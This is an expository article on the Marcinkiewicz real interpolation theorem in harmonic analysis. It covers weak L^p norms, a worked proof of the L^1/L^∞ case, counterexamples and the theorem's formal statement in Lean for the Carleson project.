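# The Marcinkiewicz real interpolation theorem and its formalization in Lean

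## Measuring functions, and checking proofs by computer

The Marcinkiewicz real interpolation theorem is a standard result of harmonic analysis, a field that Tao, in *Lecture Notes 1 for 247A*, describes very roughly as the art of bounding how large an output function can be, given the size of the input. The theorem concerns operators, which are rules that turn one function into another. The many ways to measure the size of a function form a scale. If an operator satisfies a bound at two points of that scale, then by the theorem it also satisfies a bound at every point in between. The two initial bounds may be of a weak kind that is often easier to prove, but the bounds in between are still strong.

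*Formalization of the real interpolation theorem for the Carleson project* (Portegies and Rothgang, 7 October 2026) describes a proof of a generalized version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before in any such system. Portegies and Rothgang needed the theorem for a formal proof of Carleson's theorem on Fourier series.

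### The size of a function

A measure assigns each set in a space a size from 0 to ∞, so that the sizes of separate pieces add up. Length on the line, area in the plane, and the number of points in a finite set are all measures. We write μ(S) for the measure of S. Strictly, this works only for "measurable" sets and functions, but any that one is likely to write down are measurable.

For an exponent p between 0 and ∞, the L^p norm of a function f is

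‖f‖_p = ( ∫ |f|^p dμ )^(1/p).

For p = ∞, the L^p norm of f is the smallest number that bounds |f| outside a set of measure zero. The space L^p consists of the functions whose L^p norm is finite. The norm is more sensitive to tall peaks when p is large and to long tails when p is small. A function that equals h on a set of measure m and 0 elsewhere has L^p norm h·m^(1/p). A spike of height 100 on an interval of length 1/100 therefore has L^1 norm 1, L^2 norm 10 and L^∞ norm 100. A plateau of height 1/100 and length 100 also has L^1 norm 1, but its L^2 norm is 0.1 and its L^∞ norm is 0.01.

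The function f(x) = 1/x on the half-line (0, ∞) lies in no L^p space. Its integrals from 1 to N and from 1/N to 1 both equal log N, which grows without limit, so both the tail and the peak at 0 make the L^1 norm infinite. The peak diverges faster when p is above 1, the tail diverges faster when p is below 1, and the function is unbounded, so it is not in L^∞ either. But the L^1 integral diverges only logarithmically, and a useful measure of size should reflect that.

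The distribution function makes this possible. For each height s > 0 it gives the measure of the set where f exceeds s in absolute value:

d_f(s) = μ({x : |f(x)| > s}).

It forgets where f is large and keeps only how much room the large values take up. For the example, 1/x > s exactly when x < 1/s, so d_f(s) = 1/s. The weak L^p norm, in the form that Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, use, is the largest value, or more exactly the least upper bound, over all heights s > 0, of

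s · d_f(s)^(1/p),

and for p = ∞ it is simply the L^∞ norm. With p = 1, the function 1/x gives s · (1/s) = 1 at every height. Its weak L^1 norm is 1, though its integral is infinite. The function x^(−1/p) plays the same part for any other finite p.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the weak norm never exceeds the L^p norm. On the set where |f| > s, |f|^p is above s^p, so the integral of |f|^p is at least s^p · d_f(s), and taking p-th roots gives the claim. The example 1/x shows that no bound holds in the other direction.

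The weak norm is not a true norm. Portegies and Rothgang warn that it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, under which the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. For example, the functions f(x) = 1/x and g(x) = 1/(1 − x) on the interval (0, 1) each have weak L^1 norm 1. Their sum is 1/(x(1 − x)), whose smallest value is 4, at the midpoint. At any positive height s below 4, the sum exceeds s on the whole interval, which has length 1, so s · d(s) = s. Since s can be arbitrarily close to 4, the weak L^1 norm of the sum is at least 4 (a short computation at greater heights shows that it is exactly 4), but the two separate norms add up to only 2.

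If |f + g| > s at some point, then |f| or |g| exceeds s/2 there, so d_(f+g)(s) is at most d_f(s/2) + d_g(s/2). It follows that, for p ≥ 1, the weak norm of a sum is at most twice the sum of the weak norms, a substitute for the triangle inequality that Kuznetsov (2019) records in *The legacy of Józef Marcinkiewicz*. The pair above attains this bound, since 4 = 2 · (1 + 1), so 2 is the best possible constant for p = 1. For finite p above 1, Kuznetsov notes that there is a genuine norm that is never smaller than the weak one and at most p/(p − 1) times as large. That factor tends to infinity as p approaches 1.

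### From the distribution function back to the L^p norm

The distribution function also determines the L^p norm, through an identity on which the whole theory leans. For finite p,

∫ |f|^p dμ = p ∫₀^∞ s^(p−1) · d_f(s) ds.

To see why, we can write |f(x)|^p as the integral of p·s^(p−1) over the heights s from 0 to |f(x)|, then integrate over x and exchange the two integrals. For a fixed s, the points x that contribute are those with |f(x)| > s, and their measure is d_f(s). In effect, we add up the region under the graph in horizontal layers instead of vertical strips. For example, when p = 1 and f(x) = x^(−1/2) on (0, 1), the integral is 2. The distribution function is 1 up to height 1 and 1/s² above it, and integrating it over each of these ranges gives 1, for the same total of 2.

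The identity shows how far a weak L^p bound is from bounding the L^p norm. If the weak L^p norm of f is 1, then d_f(s) is at most s^(−p), so the right-hand side is at most p times the integral of 1/s. That integral diverges, but only logarithmically, both as s tends to 0 and as s tends to infinity.

Suppose, though, that f has weak norm at most 1 at two finite exponents, p₀ and p₁, with p₀ < p < p₁. Then d_f(s) is at most s^(−p₀) and also at most s^(−p₁), and one may use whichever is better. Below height 1 that is the first, above height 1 the second, and both pieces now converge:

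∫ |f|^p dμ ≤ p/(p − p₀) + p/(p₁ − p).

Two weak bounds on a function therefore give a strong bound for each exponent p strictly between p₀ and p₁, though the right-hand side tends to infinity as p approaches either endpoint. Marcinkiewicz's theorem gives the same kind of result for operators. Its proof takes more work because an input in L^p need not have a finite norm at either p₀ or p₁, so the proof has to split the input into one part with its large values and another with its small values.

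### Operators, and the theorem in its plainest form

An operator T takes a function f to a function Tf, possibly on a different space. It has strong type (p, q) if there is a constant C such that

‖Tf‖_q ≤ C · ‖f‖_p for every f in L^p.

The operator T has weak type (p, q) if the same bound holds with the weak L^q norm of Tf on the left. Both definitions also require Tf to be measurable. Strong type implies weak type by Chebyshev's inequality.

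An operator that separates the two is the running average on (0, ∞), which sends f to the function

Tf(x) = (1/x) ∫₀^x f(y) dy.

An average of values between −M and M stays between −M and M, so T has strong type (∞, ∞) with constant 1. For f in L^1, the integral from 0 to x is at most ‖f‖_1 in absolute value, so |Tf(x)| ≤ ‖f‖_1 / x. This bound is a multiple of the running example, so T has weak type (1, 1) with constant 1. T does not have strong type (1, 1). If f equals 1 on (0, 1) and 0 afterwards, its L^1 norm is 1, but Tf(x) = 1/x for x > 1, which has infinite integral.

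The theorem also asks that the operator treat sums reasonably. T is subadditive, with constant A ≥ 1, if

|T(f + g)(x)| ≤ A · ( |Tf(x)| + |Tg(x)| )

for almost every x, that is, for all x outside a set of measure zero. Every linear operator satisfies this with A = 1, because there T(f + g) equals Tf + Tg. So do many operators that are not linear. Given a whole family of linear operators, form at each point x the largest of the absolute values that they produce. The result does not respect sums exactly, but it is subadditive with A = 1, and operators of this kind are a main reason for wanting the theorem. (Older texts often reserve "subadditive" for the case A = 1 and say "quasi-additive" for the rest.)

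Kuznetsov states the simplest form, in which input and output exponents agree. Let 1 ≤ p₀ < p₁, and let T be a subadditive operator of weak types (p₀, p₀) and (p₁, p₁). Then T has strong type (p, p) for every p strictly between p₀ and p₁, with a constant that depends only on the exponents and the constants in the two weak-type bounds. Kuznetsov takes p₁ to be finite, but the theorem also holds for p₁ = ∞, and the general version lets input and output exponents differ. The theorem and the two observations above give a strong bound for the running average on L^p for every p between 1 and ∞.

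Portegies and Rothgang remark that the interpolated bounds "(naturally) deteriorate" towards the ends, and the running average is an example where this is unavoidable. Let f(x) = x^(−a) on (0, 1) and 0 elsewhere, with a < 1/p so that f lies in L^p. On (0, 1) its running average is f/(1 − a), so the constant in the strong bound must be at least 1/(1 − a). Letting a rise towards 1/p shows that the constant must be at least p/(p − 1). This lower bound is 2 at p = 2 and 11 at p = 1.1, and it goes to infinity as p falls to 1.

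### Marcinkiewicz, Zygmund, and the theorem of Riesz and Thorin

Józef Marcinkiewicz, a Polish analyst, announced the theorem in 1939 in a brief note in the *Comptes rendus* of the Paris academy of sciences, which also introduced the weak L^p spaces. According to Kuznetsov, he also sent his former supervisor, Antoni Zygmund, a letter with a proof of the special case with end exponents 1 and 2. He returned to Poland shortly before the war, became a Soviet prisoner, and died in 1940 in the Katyń massacre of Polish officers. Zygmund reconstructed the general proof and published the full account in *On a theorem of Marcinkiewicz concerning interpolation of operators* (1956), so some authors attach both names to the theorem. The theorem has been in textbooks for decades, and Maligranda's survey for the centenary of Marcinkiewicz's birth lists more than forty books that contain it.

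Marcel Riesz had already proved an interpolation theorem in the 1920s, and his student Olof Thorin extended it in 1938. Like Marcinkiewicz's theorem, the Riesz–Thorin theorem uses bounds at two ends to derive a bound in between, but the two theorems differ in their assumptions about the operator, their assumptions at the ends, and the constant in the resulting bound.

The Riesz–Thorin theorem applies only to linear operators because its proof, given in Tao's *Lecture Notes 2 for 247A*, relies on linearity. The proof rescales so that the bounds at both endpoints are 1, then replaces the interpolation parameter with a complex number z whose real part lies between 0 and 1. Because the operator is linear, the quantity to be bounded becomes an analytic function of z. Its absolute value is at most 1 on both edges of the strip, so by the three lines lemma from complex analysis it is at most 1 inside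 the strip too. An operator that takes a largest value at each point is not linear, and the function of z then need not be analytic. Marcinkiewicz's method is called "real" interpolation because it cuts functions by height instead of using complex numbers. *An Essay on the Interpolation Theorem of Józef Marcinkiewicz* (Iwaniec, 2011) extends the method to certain nonlinear operators from the study of differential equations.

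Riesz–Thorin also needs strong bounds at both endpoints, whereas Marcinkiewicz needs only weak ones. This difference matters even for linear operators. The running average is linear but has no strong bound on L^1, so Riesz–Thorin cannot use L^1 as an endpoint. The same is true of the Hilbert transform, a linear operator central to the study of Fourier series, which has a strong bound on L^2, only a weak one on L^1, and none on L^∞.

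The older theorem, Riesz–Thorin, gives clearly better constants than Marcinkiewicz. If the end constants are N₀ and N₁, and the intermediate exponent lies a fraction θ of the way between the end exponents (measured in reciprocals), Riesz–Thorin gives the constant N₀^(1−θ) · N₁^θ. Marcinkiewicz gives the same product multiplied by a factor that grows without limit as the intermediate exponent approaches either end. Kuznetsov quotes a version of this factor from Zygmund's monograph. When the input and output exponents are equal, it contains the same sum p/|p − p₀| + p/|p − p₁| as the single-function calculation above.

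The loss is sometimes real, as with the running average, and sometimes an artefact of the method. An example of the second case is the operator that replaces a function on the line, on each interval between consecutive integers, by its average over that interval. It has strong bounds with constant 1 on L^1 and L^∞, so Riesz–Thorin gives constant 1 on every L^p between. Tao notes that real interpolation also works here, but needs a further trick to remove the extra constant. Unlike Riesz–Thorin, Marcinkiewicz's theorem also requires the output exponent to be at least the input exponent. Kuznetsov cites a counterexample that R. A. Hunt constructed in 1964 to show that the theorem fails without this restriction.

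### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A proof on paper can omit steps and still persuade a trained reader, who can fill them in, but a formal proof must include every step. *The Carleson Project* (van Doorn, 2025) introduces Lean as an open-source programming language and interactive theorem prover, under development since 2013. Formalizing mathematics in Lean means writing definitions, statements and detailed proofs in its language, so that Lean can check the proofs down to the axioms of mathematics.

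Lean users rarely write the lowest-level steps of a proof by hand. They give short commands, called tactics, that mean roughly "simplify this expression" or "apply that lemma", and Lean expands them into a complete proof, usually far longer than what the user typed. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then goes through the expanded proof and accepts it only if each step follows by one of a fixed list of logical rules. A proof "checks" if the kernel accepts it. A faulty tactic or a careless user can produce a proof with a false step, but the kernel will reject it unless the kernel itself has a fault. A reader can therefore trust a formal proof without trusting its author or the large and changing body of software around the kernel.

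People writing proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, its shared mathematical library, rather than starting from the bare axioms. Mathlib is a single body of code covering both algebra and analysis, which Rothgang (2025) calls monolithic in *The Carleson Project*. In October 2024 it had more than 1.5 million lines and was growing by about twenty contributions a day, according to van Doorn (2024) in *Formalizing Carleson's theorem*. When Portegies and Rothgang began, Mathlib already contained much of the measure theory they needed, but not the weak norm or the notion of weak type, so these had to be added first.

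The identity for the L^p norm gives an idea of what a formal statement looks like. In the Carleson project's *The Marcinkiewisz real interpolation theorem*, the documentation of the Lean proof, it reads, in ordinary notation,

∫ |g|^q dν = (2A)^q · q ∫₀^∞ s^(q−1) · d_g(2As) ds.

With 2A = 1 this is the identity given earlier, and the general case follows by a change of variable. The scaling is included because the proof of the theorem needs the distribution function at 2A times a given height, where A is the constant of subadditivity. The statement explicitly assumes that q and A are positive and that g is measurable in a suitable sense. It does not assume that the space is a countable union of pieces of finite measure, although the usual textbook theorem for exchanging two integrals does. An author working on paper might pass over this point, but the Lean proof has to cover spaces that are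 not such unions.

As Becker and colleagues point out, the kernel establishes that the proofs are correct, but not that the definitions and statements match what mathematicians mean by them. Suppose someone had defined the weak L^p norm with s^p in place of s, as the largest value of s^p · d_f(s)^(1/p). This agrees with the right definition for p = 1 but is wrong for other exponents, and the kernel would still accept any correct proof about it. People have to catch such errors, either by reading the definitions or, as Becker and colleagues recommend, by proving simple facts that the right definition must satisfy. For example, doubling a function should double its norm. The faulty definition multiplies the value by 2^p instead, so an attempt to prove the doubling rule in Lean would fail for every finite exponent except 1.

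## The simplest case: a weak bound on L^1 and a bound on L^∞

The running average on (0, ∞) has weak type (1, 1) and strong type (∞, ∞), each with constant 1. Many operators in analysis satisfy bounds of these two types, and the standard example is the Hardy–Littlewood maximal function. For all such operators, Marcinkiewicz's theorem has a short proof that contains the main idea of the general proof.

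Let T be a subadditive operator with A = 1, so that |T(f + g)| ≤ |Tf| + |Tg| almost everywhere. Suppose that

s · d_(Tf)(s) ≤ C₀ · ‖f‖_1 for every f in L^1 and every s > 0, and

‖Tf‖_∞ ≤ C₁ · ‖f‖_∞ for every f in L^∞.

Then, for every finite p above 1 and every f in L^p,

‖Tf‖_p ≤ 2 · (p/(p − 1))^(1/p) · C₀^(1/p) · C₁^(1−1/p) · ‖f‖_p.

We assume that Tf is measurable for every f in L^p. We may also assume that C₀ and C₁ are positive, since a bound that holds with constant 0 also holds with any positive constant.

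### Cutting the input at one height

A function in L^p can lie outside both L^1 and L^∞, and then neither of the two bounds applies to it. For example, let

f(x) = x^(−1/3) for 0 < x ≤ 1, and f(x) = 1/x for x > 1.

The integral of f² is 3 + 1 = 4, so f has L^2 norm 2. But f is unbounded near 0, and its tail has infinite integral.

The remedy is to cut f by height. The truncation of f at height h equals f where |f| ≤ h and 0 elsewhere. The complementary part is what remains: it equals f where |f| > h and 0 elsewhere. The truncation never exceeds h, so it lies in L^∞. The complementary part lies in L^1, for the following reason. Where |f| > h, the ratio |f|/h is above 1, so |f| is at most |f| · (|f|/h)^(p−1). Integrating this gives

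∫_(|f|>h) |f| dμ ≤ h^(1−p) · ‖f‖_p^p,

and the right-hand side is finite. Each part of f therefore falls under one of the two bounds.

Now fix a height s > 0 and cut f at s/C₁. Write g for the truncation and b for the complementary part, so that f = g + b. Since |g| is at most s/C₁, the L^∞ bound gives |Tg| ≤ s almost everywhere. By subadditivity,

|Tf| ≤ |Tg| + |Tb| ≤ s + |Tb|.

At almost every point where |Tf| exceeds 2s, |Tb| must therefore exceed s. The weak bound, applied to b, limits how much room such points can take up:

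d_(Tf)(2s) ≤ d_(Tb)(s) ≤ (C₀/s) · ∫_(|f|>s/C₁) |f| dμ.

The set of measure zero excluded by "almost every" may change with s, but this is not a problem because the inequality compares measures at one height at a time.

### Adding up the heights

One could now insert the earlier estimate for the complementary part, with h = s/C₁. The result is

d_(Tf)(2s) ≤ C₀ · C₁^(p−1) · ‖f‖_p^p / s^p,

so T has weak type (p, p) with constant 2 · C₀^(1/p) · C₁^(1−1/p). But a distribution function that decays like s^(−p) does not guarantee a finite L^p norm, as the function x^(−1/p) shows. To get a strong bound, we have to keep the integral over the complementary part as it stands and first add up all the heights.

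The identity between the L^p norm and the distribution function, with the heights written as 2s, gives

‖Tf‖_p^p = 2^p · p ∫₀^∞ s^(p−1) · d_(Tf)(2s) ds

≤ 2^p · p · C₀ ∫₀^∞ s^(p−2) · ( ∫_(|f|>s/C₁) |f(x)| dμ(x) ) ds.

Next, exchange the two integrals. A point x contributes |f(x)| at exactly those heights s for which |f(x)| > s/C₁, that is, for s below C₁|f(x)|. The double integral is therefore equal to

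∫ |f(x)| · ( ∫₀^(C₁|f(x)|) s^(p−2) ds ) dμ(x).

Because p is above 1, the inner integral is finite, and it equals (C₁|f(x)|)^(p−1)/(p − 1). Multiplying by |f(x)| turns the power p − 1 into p, so what remains is a multiple of the integral of |f|^p:

‖Tf‖_p^p ≤ 2^p · (p/(p − 1)) · C₀ · C₁^(p−1) · ‖f‖_p^p.

Taking p-th roots completes the proof.

The exchange is valid even on a space that is not a countable union of sets of finite measure, because only the points where f is not zero matter. These points form the union of the sets where |f| > 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and each of these sets has finite measure by Chebyshev's inequality. The Carleson project's Lean file has a separate lemma for this.

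For the running average T and the function f above, the constant at p = 2 is 2√2 and ‖f‖_2 = 2, so the theorem gives ‖Tf‖_2 ≤ 4√2, about 5.66. Direct integration gives Tf(x) = (3/2) · x^(−1/3) for x ≤ 1 and (3/2 + log x)/x for x > 1. The squares of these integrate to 6.75 and 7.25, so the exact L^2 norm of Tf is √14, about 3.74.

### How large the constant is

Scaling determines the exponents 1/p and 1 − 1/p on C₀ and C₁. If we double T, then C₀, C₁ and the norm of the output all double, so the two exponents must add to 1. If we double the measure on the output space, C₀ doubles, C₁ stays the same, and the L^p norm of the output grows by a factor of 2^(1/p), so the exponent of C₀ must be 1/p. Under these weaker assumptions, the constant is 2 · (p/(p − 1))^(1/p) times the Riesz–Thorin constant.

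At p = 2 the whole constant is about 2.83 · √(C₀C₁). At p = 10 it is about 2.02 · C₀^0.1 · C₁^0.9, so it depends mostly on C₁, the constant in the L^∞ bound. At p = 1.1 it is about 17.7 · C₀^0.91 · C₁^0.09.

Vybiral (2022), in *Harmonic Analysis*, gives the same argument for the maximal function in n-dimensional space, where one can take C₀ = 5^n and C₁ = 1. His constant, 2 · (5^n · p/(p − 1))^(1/p), agrees with the general formula. The estimate in the Carleson project's Lean file also agrees with it. That estimate covers general exponents and has one term for each endpoint whose output exponent is finite. With endpoints (1, 1) and (∞, ∞) and A = 1, the term for ∞ vanishes, leaving exactly the constant above. There is only one term because Tg never exceeds s, so the truncation contributes nothing.

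The number 2 is partly an artefact. It comes from dividing the height 2s evenly between Tg and Tb, and an uneven division does better at most exponents. At an output height t, choose a fraction θ between 0 and 1, cut f at θt/C₁, and use the weak bound for Tb at height (1 − θ)t. The same calculation then gives the factor

(p/(p − 1))^(1/p) / ( (1 − θ)^(1/p) · θ^(1−1/p) ),

which is smallest when θ = 1 − 1/p. With this choice the factor becomes p^(1/p) · p/(p − 1). The following table compares the two when C₀ = C₁ = 1. Its last column is p/(p − 1), the lower bound found earlier for the running average.

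| p | even division | best division | needed for the running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 1.40 | 1.11 |

The best division gives the constant p^(1/p) · p/(p − 1), which is close to optimal. Any proof that uses only the theorem's assumptions also applies to the running average, whose norm on L^p is p/(p − 1), so it can improve the constant by at most a factor of p^(1/p). This factor is never more than about 1.44, and it tends to 1 as p falls to 1, where the constants are large.

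### Near p = 1

As p falls to 1, the constant grows roughly like 2C₀/(p − 1). With C₀ = C₁ = 1, the constant is about 193 at p = 1.01. In the proof, this growth comes from integrating s^(p−2) over heights s from 0 to C₁|f(x)|. At p = 1 the integrand is 1/s, whose integral diverges at small heights, where the weak bound allows the output to spread over a very large set.

The running average really does spread out in this way. The earlier example, f equal to 1 on (0, 1) and 0 afterwards, has L^p norm 1 for every p. Its running average is 1 on (0, 1) and 1/x beyond, so

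‖Tf‖_p^p = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x^(−p) dx = 1 + 1/(p − 1) = p/(p − 1).

The norm of the output is therefore (p/(p − 1))^(1/p) for every p. This is exactly half the theorem's upper bound, and it is the factor that makes the theorem's constant grow. At p = 1 the norm is infinite, so the two assumptions cannot imply any strong bound on L^1.

The same happens in higher dimensions. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of the function that equals 1 on the unit ball of d-dimensional space and 0 elsewhere. Its maximal function is comparable to (1 + |x|)^(−d), which has a finite L^p norm if and only if p is above 1.

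By contrast, the weak-type constant from the proof, 2 · C₀^(1/p) · C₁^(1−1/p), tends to 2C₀ as p → 1. The factor (p/(p − 1))^(1/p) enters only when the proof turns the weak-type bounds into a strong bound.

If we measure Tf only on a set Y of finite measure ν(Y), then we can save part of the strong bound as well. For heights s below 1, replace the weak bound by the obvious fact that no subset of Y has measure above ν(Y). For the other heights, proceed as before with p = 1. The result is

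∫_Y |Tf| dν ≤ 2 · ν(Y) + 2C₀ ∫_(C₁|f|>1) |f| · log(C₁|f|) dμ.

An extra logarithm on the input compensates for the missing constant, and it is needed even on a bounded interval. Take Y = (0, 1) and, for N > 1, let f equal N on (0, 1/N) and 0 elsewhere. Then f has L^1 norm 1 for every N, but the integral of its running average over Y is 1 + log N. The right-hand side of the inequality is 2 + 2 log N, again exactly twice the integral.

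### Why one fixed cut is not enough

One cut is enough to interpolate between two norms of a single function. Tao takes a function f with norm 1 at two finite exponents, p₀ < p₁, and splits it at height 1 into "a broad flat piece and a narrow tall piece". For an exponent p between them, |f|^p is at most |f|^(p₀) on the flat piece and at most |f|^(p₁) on the tall one, so the integral of |f|^p is at most 2. Tao calls this a prototype of real interpolation. The argument requires both norms to be finite, which may not hold for the input of an operator.

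Take again the function f that equals x^(−1/3) up to x = 1 and 1/x afterwards, with the running average and p = 2, but cut f at the fixed height 1. The complementary part is x^(−1/3) on (0, 1), with L^1 norm 3/2, so the distribution function of its running average is at most 1.5/s. To bound the L^2 norm, we multiply this bound by s and integrate over s, but the product is the constant 1.5, whose integral up to infinity diverges.

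The truncation fails at the other end, for heights below 1. The L^∞ bound ensures that its output is at most 1, but it doesn't limit the measure of the set where the output exceeds a given height below 1. The output could equal 1 on the whole half-line and still satisfy this bound, and its L^2 norm would then be infinite.

Moving the cut with s fixes both problems. For s ≥ 1, the complementary part at height s is supported on (0, s^(−3)) and has L^1 norm 1.5/s². The weak bound improves from 1.5/s to 1.5/s³, and after multiplication by s its integral from 1 to infinity converges to 1.5. For s < 1, the lower cut keeps the truncation's output at or below s, so we only need to count the output of the complementary part. That part now extends to x = 1/s, and its L^1 norm rises to 1.5 + log(1/s). The weak bound is this norm divided by s, and the weight s in the integral cancels the division, leaving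 1.5 + log(1/s), whose integral from 0 to 1 is 2.5. The two integrals add up to 4, and multiplying by 2^p · p = 8 gives 32, the square of the bound 4√2 found earlier.

The same happens for every f in L^p. If the complementary part is fixed, the bound decays only like 1/s for large s, which is too slow for any p above 1. Raising the cut as s grows also shrinks the complementary part, and exchanging the integrals gives the combined gain exactly.

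### What the proof asks of the operator

The proof uses subadditivity once, to get from f = g + b to |Tf| ≤ |Tg| + |Tb|. If T is subadditive only up to a constant A, this step has 2As in place of 2s, and the final constant gains a factor A. The proof never uses linearity or multiplies an input by a number, so T(2f) need not equal 2Tf.

One such operator T takes the smaller of 1 and the running average of |f| at each point. It is subadditive with A = 1 and inherits both endpoint bounds from the running average. But if f equals 1 on (0, 1), then Tf and T(2f) both equal 1 there, so T(2f) is not 2Tf. Textbooks often require T to be sublinear, which means that it must also respect multiplication by numbers. Becker and colleagues drop this condition from their formal version, so the output values don't need to support multiplication by numbers.

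The theorem fails without subadditivity. Let T be the operator on functions on (0, ∞) that sends f to 0 if f lies in L^1 or in L^∞, and to the constant function 1 otherwise. Both endpoint bounds hold with arbitrarily small constants, but T sends the function f from the example above, which has L^2 norm 2, to a function with infinite L^2 norm. The endpoint bounds apply only to functions in L^1 or in L^∞, and the proof extends them to the rest of L^p only through the inequality |Tf| ≤ |Tg| + |Tb|. The inequality fails for this T because Tg and Tb are both 0 and Tf is 1.

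The inequality only has to hold when g and b are the two parts of one function cut at some height. The Carleson project's Lean file defines this narrower condition separately, and the main estimates there assume nothing more about how T acts on sums. Iwaniec adapts the cutting method to an operator further from linear, which sends a function to the nearest member of a given subspace in the L^p norm. For p = 2 this operator is the orthogonal projection, which is linear, but for other exponents it is generally not linear.

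## The general theorem and its statement in Lean

In the simplest case, each endpoint bound has the same exponent for the input and the output. For many operators the two exponents differ. For example, let S take a function f on the line to the function on the upper half-plane whose value at (x, r), with r > 0, is the average of f over the interval from x to x + r:

Sf(x, r) = (1/r) ∫_x^(x+r) f(y) dy.

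If |Sf(x, r)| > s, then r < ‖f‖_1/s. For each fixed r, Sf(x, r), as a function of x, has L^1 norm at most ‖f‖_1, so by Chebyshev's inequality its absolute value exceeds s on a set of length at most ‖f‖_1/s. So |Sf| > s on a region of the half-plane with area at most (‖f‖_1/s)², which means that S has weak type (1, 2) with constant 1. S also has weak type (2, 4) with constant 1. The square of an average is at most the average of the square, so S(|f|²) exceeds s² wherever |Sf| exceeds s, and by the weak type (1, 2) bound this happens on an area of at most (‖f‖_2²/s²)².

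The general theorem applies to such operators. In the version that Becker and colleagues state, (X, μ) and (Y, ν) are measure spaces, and T takes functions on X to functions on Y. The four endpoint exponents lie in (0, ∞] and satisfy

p₀ ≤ q₀, p₁ ≤ q₁ and q₀ ≠ q₁.

A number t strictly between 0 and 1 fixes the intermediate exponents p and q:

1/p = (1 − t)/p₀ + t/p₁ and 1/q = (1 − t)/q₀ + t/q₁,

where 1/∞ counts as 0. The theorem makes three assumptions about T:

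- There is a constant A ≥ 1 such that |T(f + g)| ≤ A · (|Tf| + |Tg|) almost everywhere on Y, whenever each of f and g lies in L^(p₀) or in L^(p₁).
- Tf is measurable for every f in L^p.
- T has weak type (p₀, q₀) and weak type (p₁, q₁).

Then T has strong type (p, q). For the operator S and t = 1/2, the formulas give 1/p = 3/4 and 1/q = 3/8, so S has strong type (4/3, 8/3).

### The plane of exponents

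The hypotheses on the exponents are easier to remember as a picture in which each pair (p, q) is the point (1/p, 1/q) in the plane. The pair (∞, ∞) is the origin, and (1, 1) is the opposite corner of the unit square. Exponents below 1 give points outside the square. The formulas for p and q place the interpolated point on the segment between the two endpoints, a fraction t of the way from the first to the second.

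Tao calls such a plot a type diagram. Under some technical conditions, an operator with weak bounds at two points of the diagram has strong bounds at every point of the open segment between them. For the running average, the segment is the diagonal of the unit square. For S, it runs from (1, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/4), along a line through the origin.

The conditions p₀ ≤ q₀ and p₁ ≤ q₁ put both endpoints on or below the diagonal, so the whole segment lies there and p ≤ q. The condition q₀ ≠ q₁ rules out horizontal segments. It also makes q finite, because 1/q is 0 only if q₀ and q₁ are both infinite. Since p ≤ q, p is finite as well.

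The theorem allows vertical segments, where p₀ = p₁, and they are the easy case. Every f in L^p then lies in both endpoint spaces, so Tf has two finite weak norms, and the calculation for a single function gives the strong bound without cutting f. The Carleson project's estimate for this case does not assume that T is subadditive. In *Topics in Harmonic Analysis*, Yung also treats vertical segments separately and calls the condition q₀ ≠ q₁ "crucial" there.

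### Horizontal segments and points above the diagonal

A simple operator shows why the segment cannot be horizontal. On (0, ∞), fix a finite q and let

Tf(x) = x^(−1/q) · ∫₀¹ f(y) dy.

For p ≥ 1, the absolute value of the integral is at most ‖f‖_p. The function x^(−1/q) has weak L^q norm 1 and infinite L^q norm. So T has weak type (p, q) with constant 1 for every p ≥ 1, but it does not have strong type (p, q) for any such p. With q = 4, the endpoints (1, 4) and (2, 4) satisfy every hypothesis of the theorem except q₀ ≠ q₁, and the conclusion fails at every point between them.

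The theorem also fails above the diagonal, where p exceeds q. The counterexample comes from Hunt (1964), in *An Extension of the Marcinkiewicz Interpolation Theorem to Lorentz Spaces*. It is the running average with an additional power of x:

Tf(x) = x^(−a−1) · ∫₀^x f(y) dy, with a > 0.

Take a = 1/4. By Hölder's inequality, the integral from 0 to x is at most x^(1−1/p) · ‖f‖_p in absolute value, for every p ≥ 1. Therefore |Tf(x)| is at most x^(−1/q) · ‖f‖_p, where 1/q = 1/p + 1/4, and T has weak type (p, q) with constant 1. In particular, it has weak types (4/3, 1) and (4, 2). The midpoint of the segment between them is the pair (2, 4/3), but T does not have strong type (2, 4/3). To see this, let

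f(x) = x^(−1/2) · |log x|^(−3/4) for 0 < x < 1/10, and f(x) = 0 elsewhere.

The square of f is 1/(x · |log x|^(3/2)), which has a finite integral, so f lies in L^2. Since f decreases on (0, 1/10), its average over (0, x) is at least f(x), so Tf(x) ≥ x^(−1/4) · f(x) there. Raising the right-hand side to the power 4/3 gives 1/(x · |log x|), whose integral diverges at 0, so the L^(4/3) norm of Tf is infinite. Hunt concludes that the result itself, not just its proof, fails in the "upper triangle".

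### The statement in Lean

In the code, the theorem is called exists_hasStrongType_real_interpolation. The version below omits the opening declarations and three bounds on constants, relabels and reorders the hypotheses, and writes C for C_realInterpolation, the project's formula for the final constant.

```
theorem exists_hasStrongType_real_interpolation
    (below₀ : p₀ ∈ Ioc 0 q₀) (below₁ : p₁ ∈ Ioc 0 q₁)
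    (distinct : q₀ ≠ q₁) (inside : t ∈ Ioo 0 1)
    (input : p⁻¹ = (1 - t) / p₀ + t / p₁)
    (output : q⁻¹ = (1 - t) / q₀ + t / q₁)
    (weak₀ : HasWeakType T p₀ q₀ μ ν C₀)
    (weak₁ : HasWeakType T p₁ q₁ μ ν C₁)
    (meas : ∀ f, MemLp f p μ → AEStronglyMeasurable (T f) ν)
    (subadd : AESubadditiveOn T
      (fun f ↦ MemLp f p₀ μ ∨ MemLp f p₁ μ) A ν) :
    HasStrongType T p q μ ν C
```

Each pair of round brackets holds one hypothesis. The part before the colon is a name the proof can use for the hypothesis, and the part after the colon is the assumption. The conclusion follows the last colon.

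The first two hypotheses use Ioc, Mathlib's name for an interval open on the left and closed on the right, so p₀ ∈ Ioc 0 q₀ means 0 < p₀ ≤ q₀. Ioo is an open interval, so t lies strictly between 0 and 1. The exponents have the type ENNReal, the numbers from 0 to ∞, in which dividing a finite number by ∞ gives 0. The formulas for p and q therefore need no separate case for infinite exponents. Subtraction in this type gives 0 when the ordinary result would be negative, but this doesn't affect 1 − t because t is less than 1.

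The three omitted bounds are A ≥ 1, C₀ > 0 and C₁ > 0. Assuming them loses no generality, since one can always enlarge a constant.

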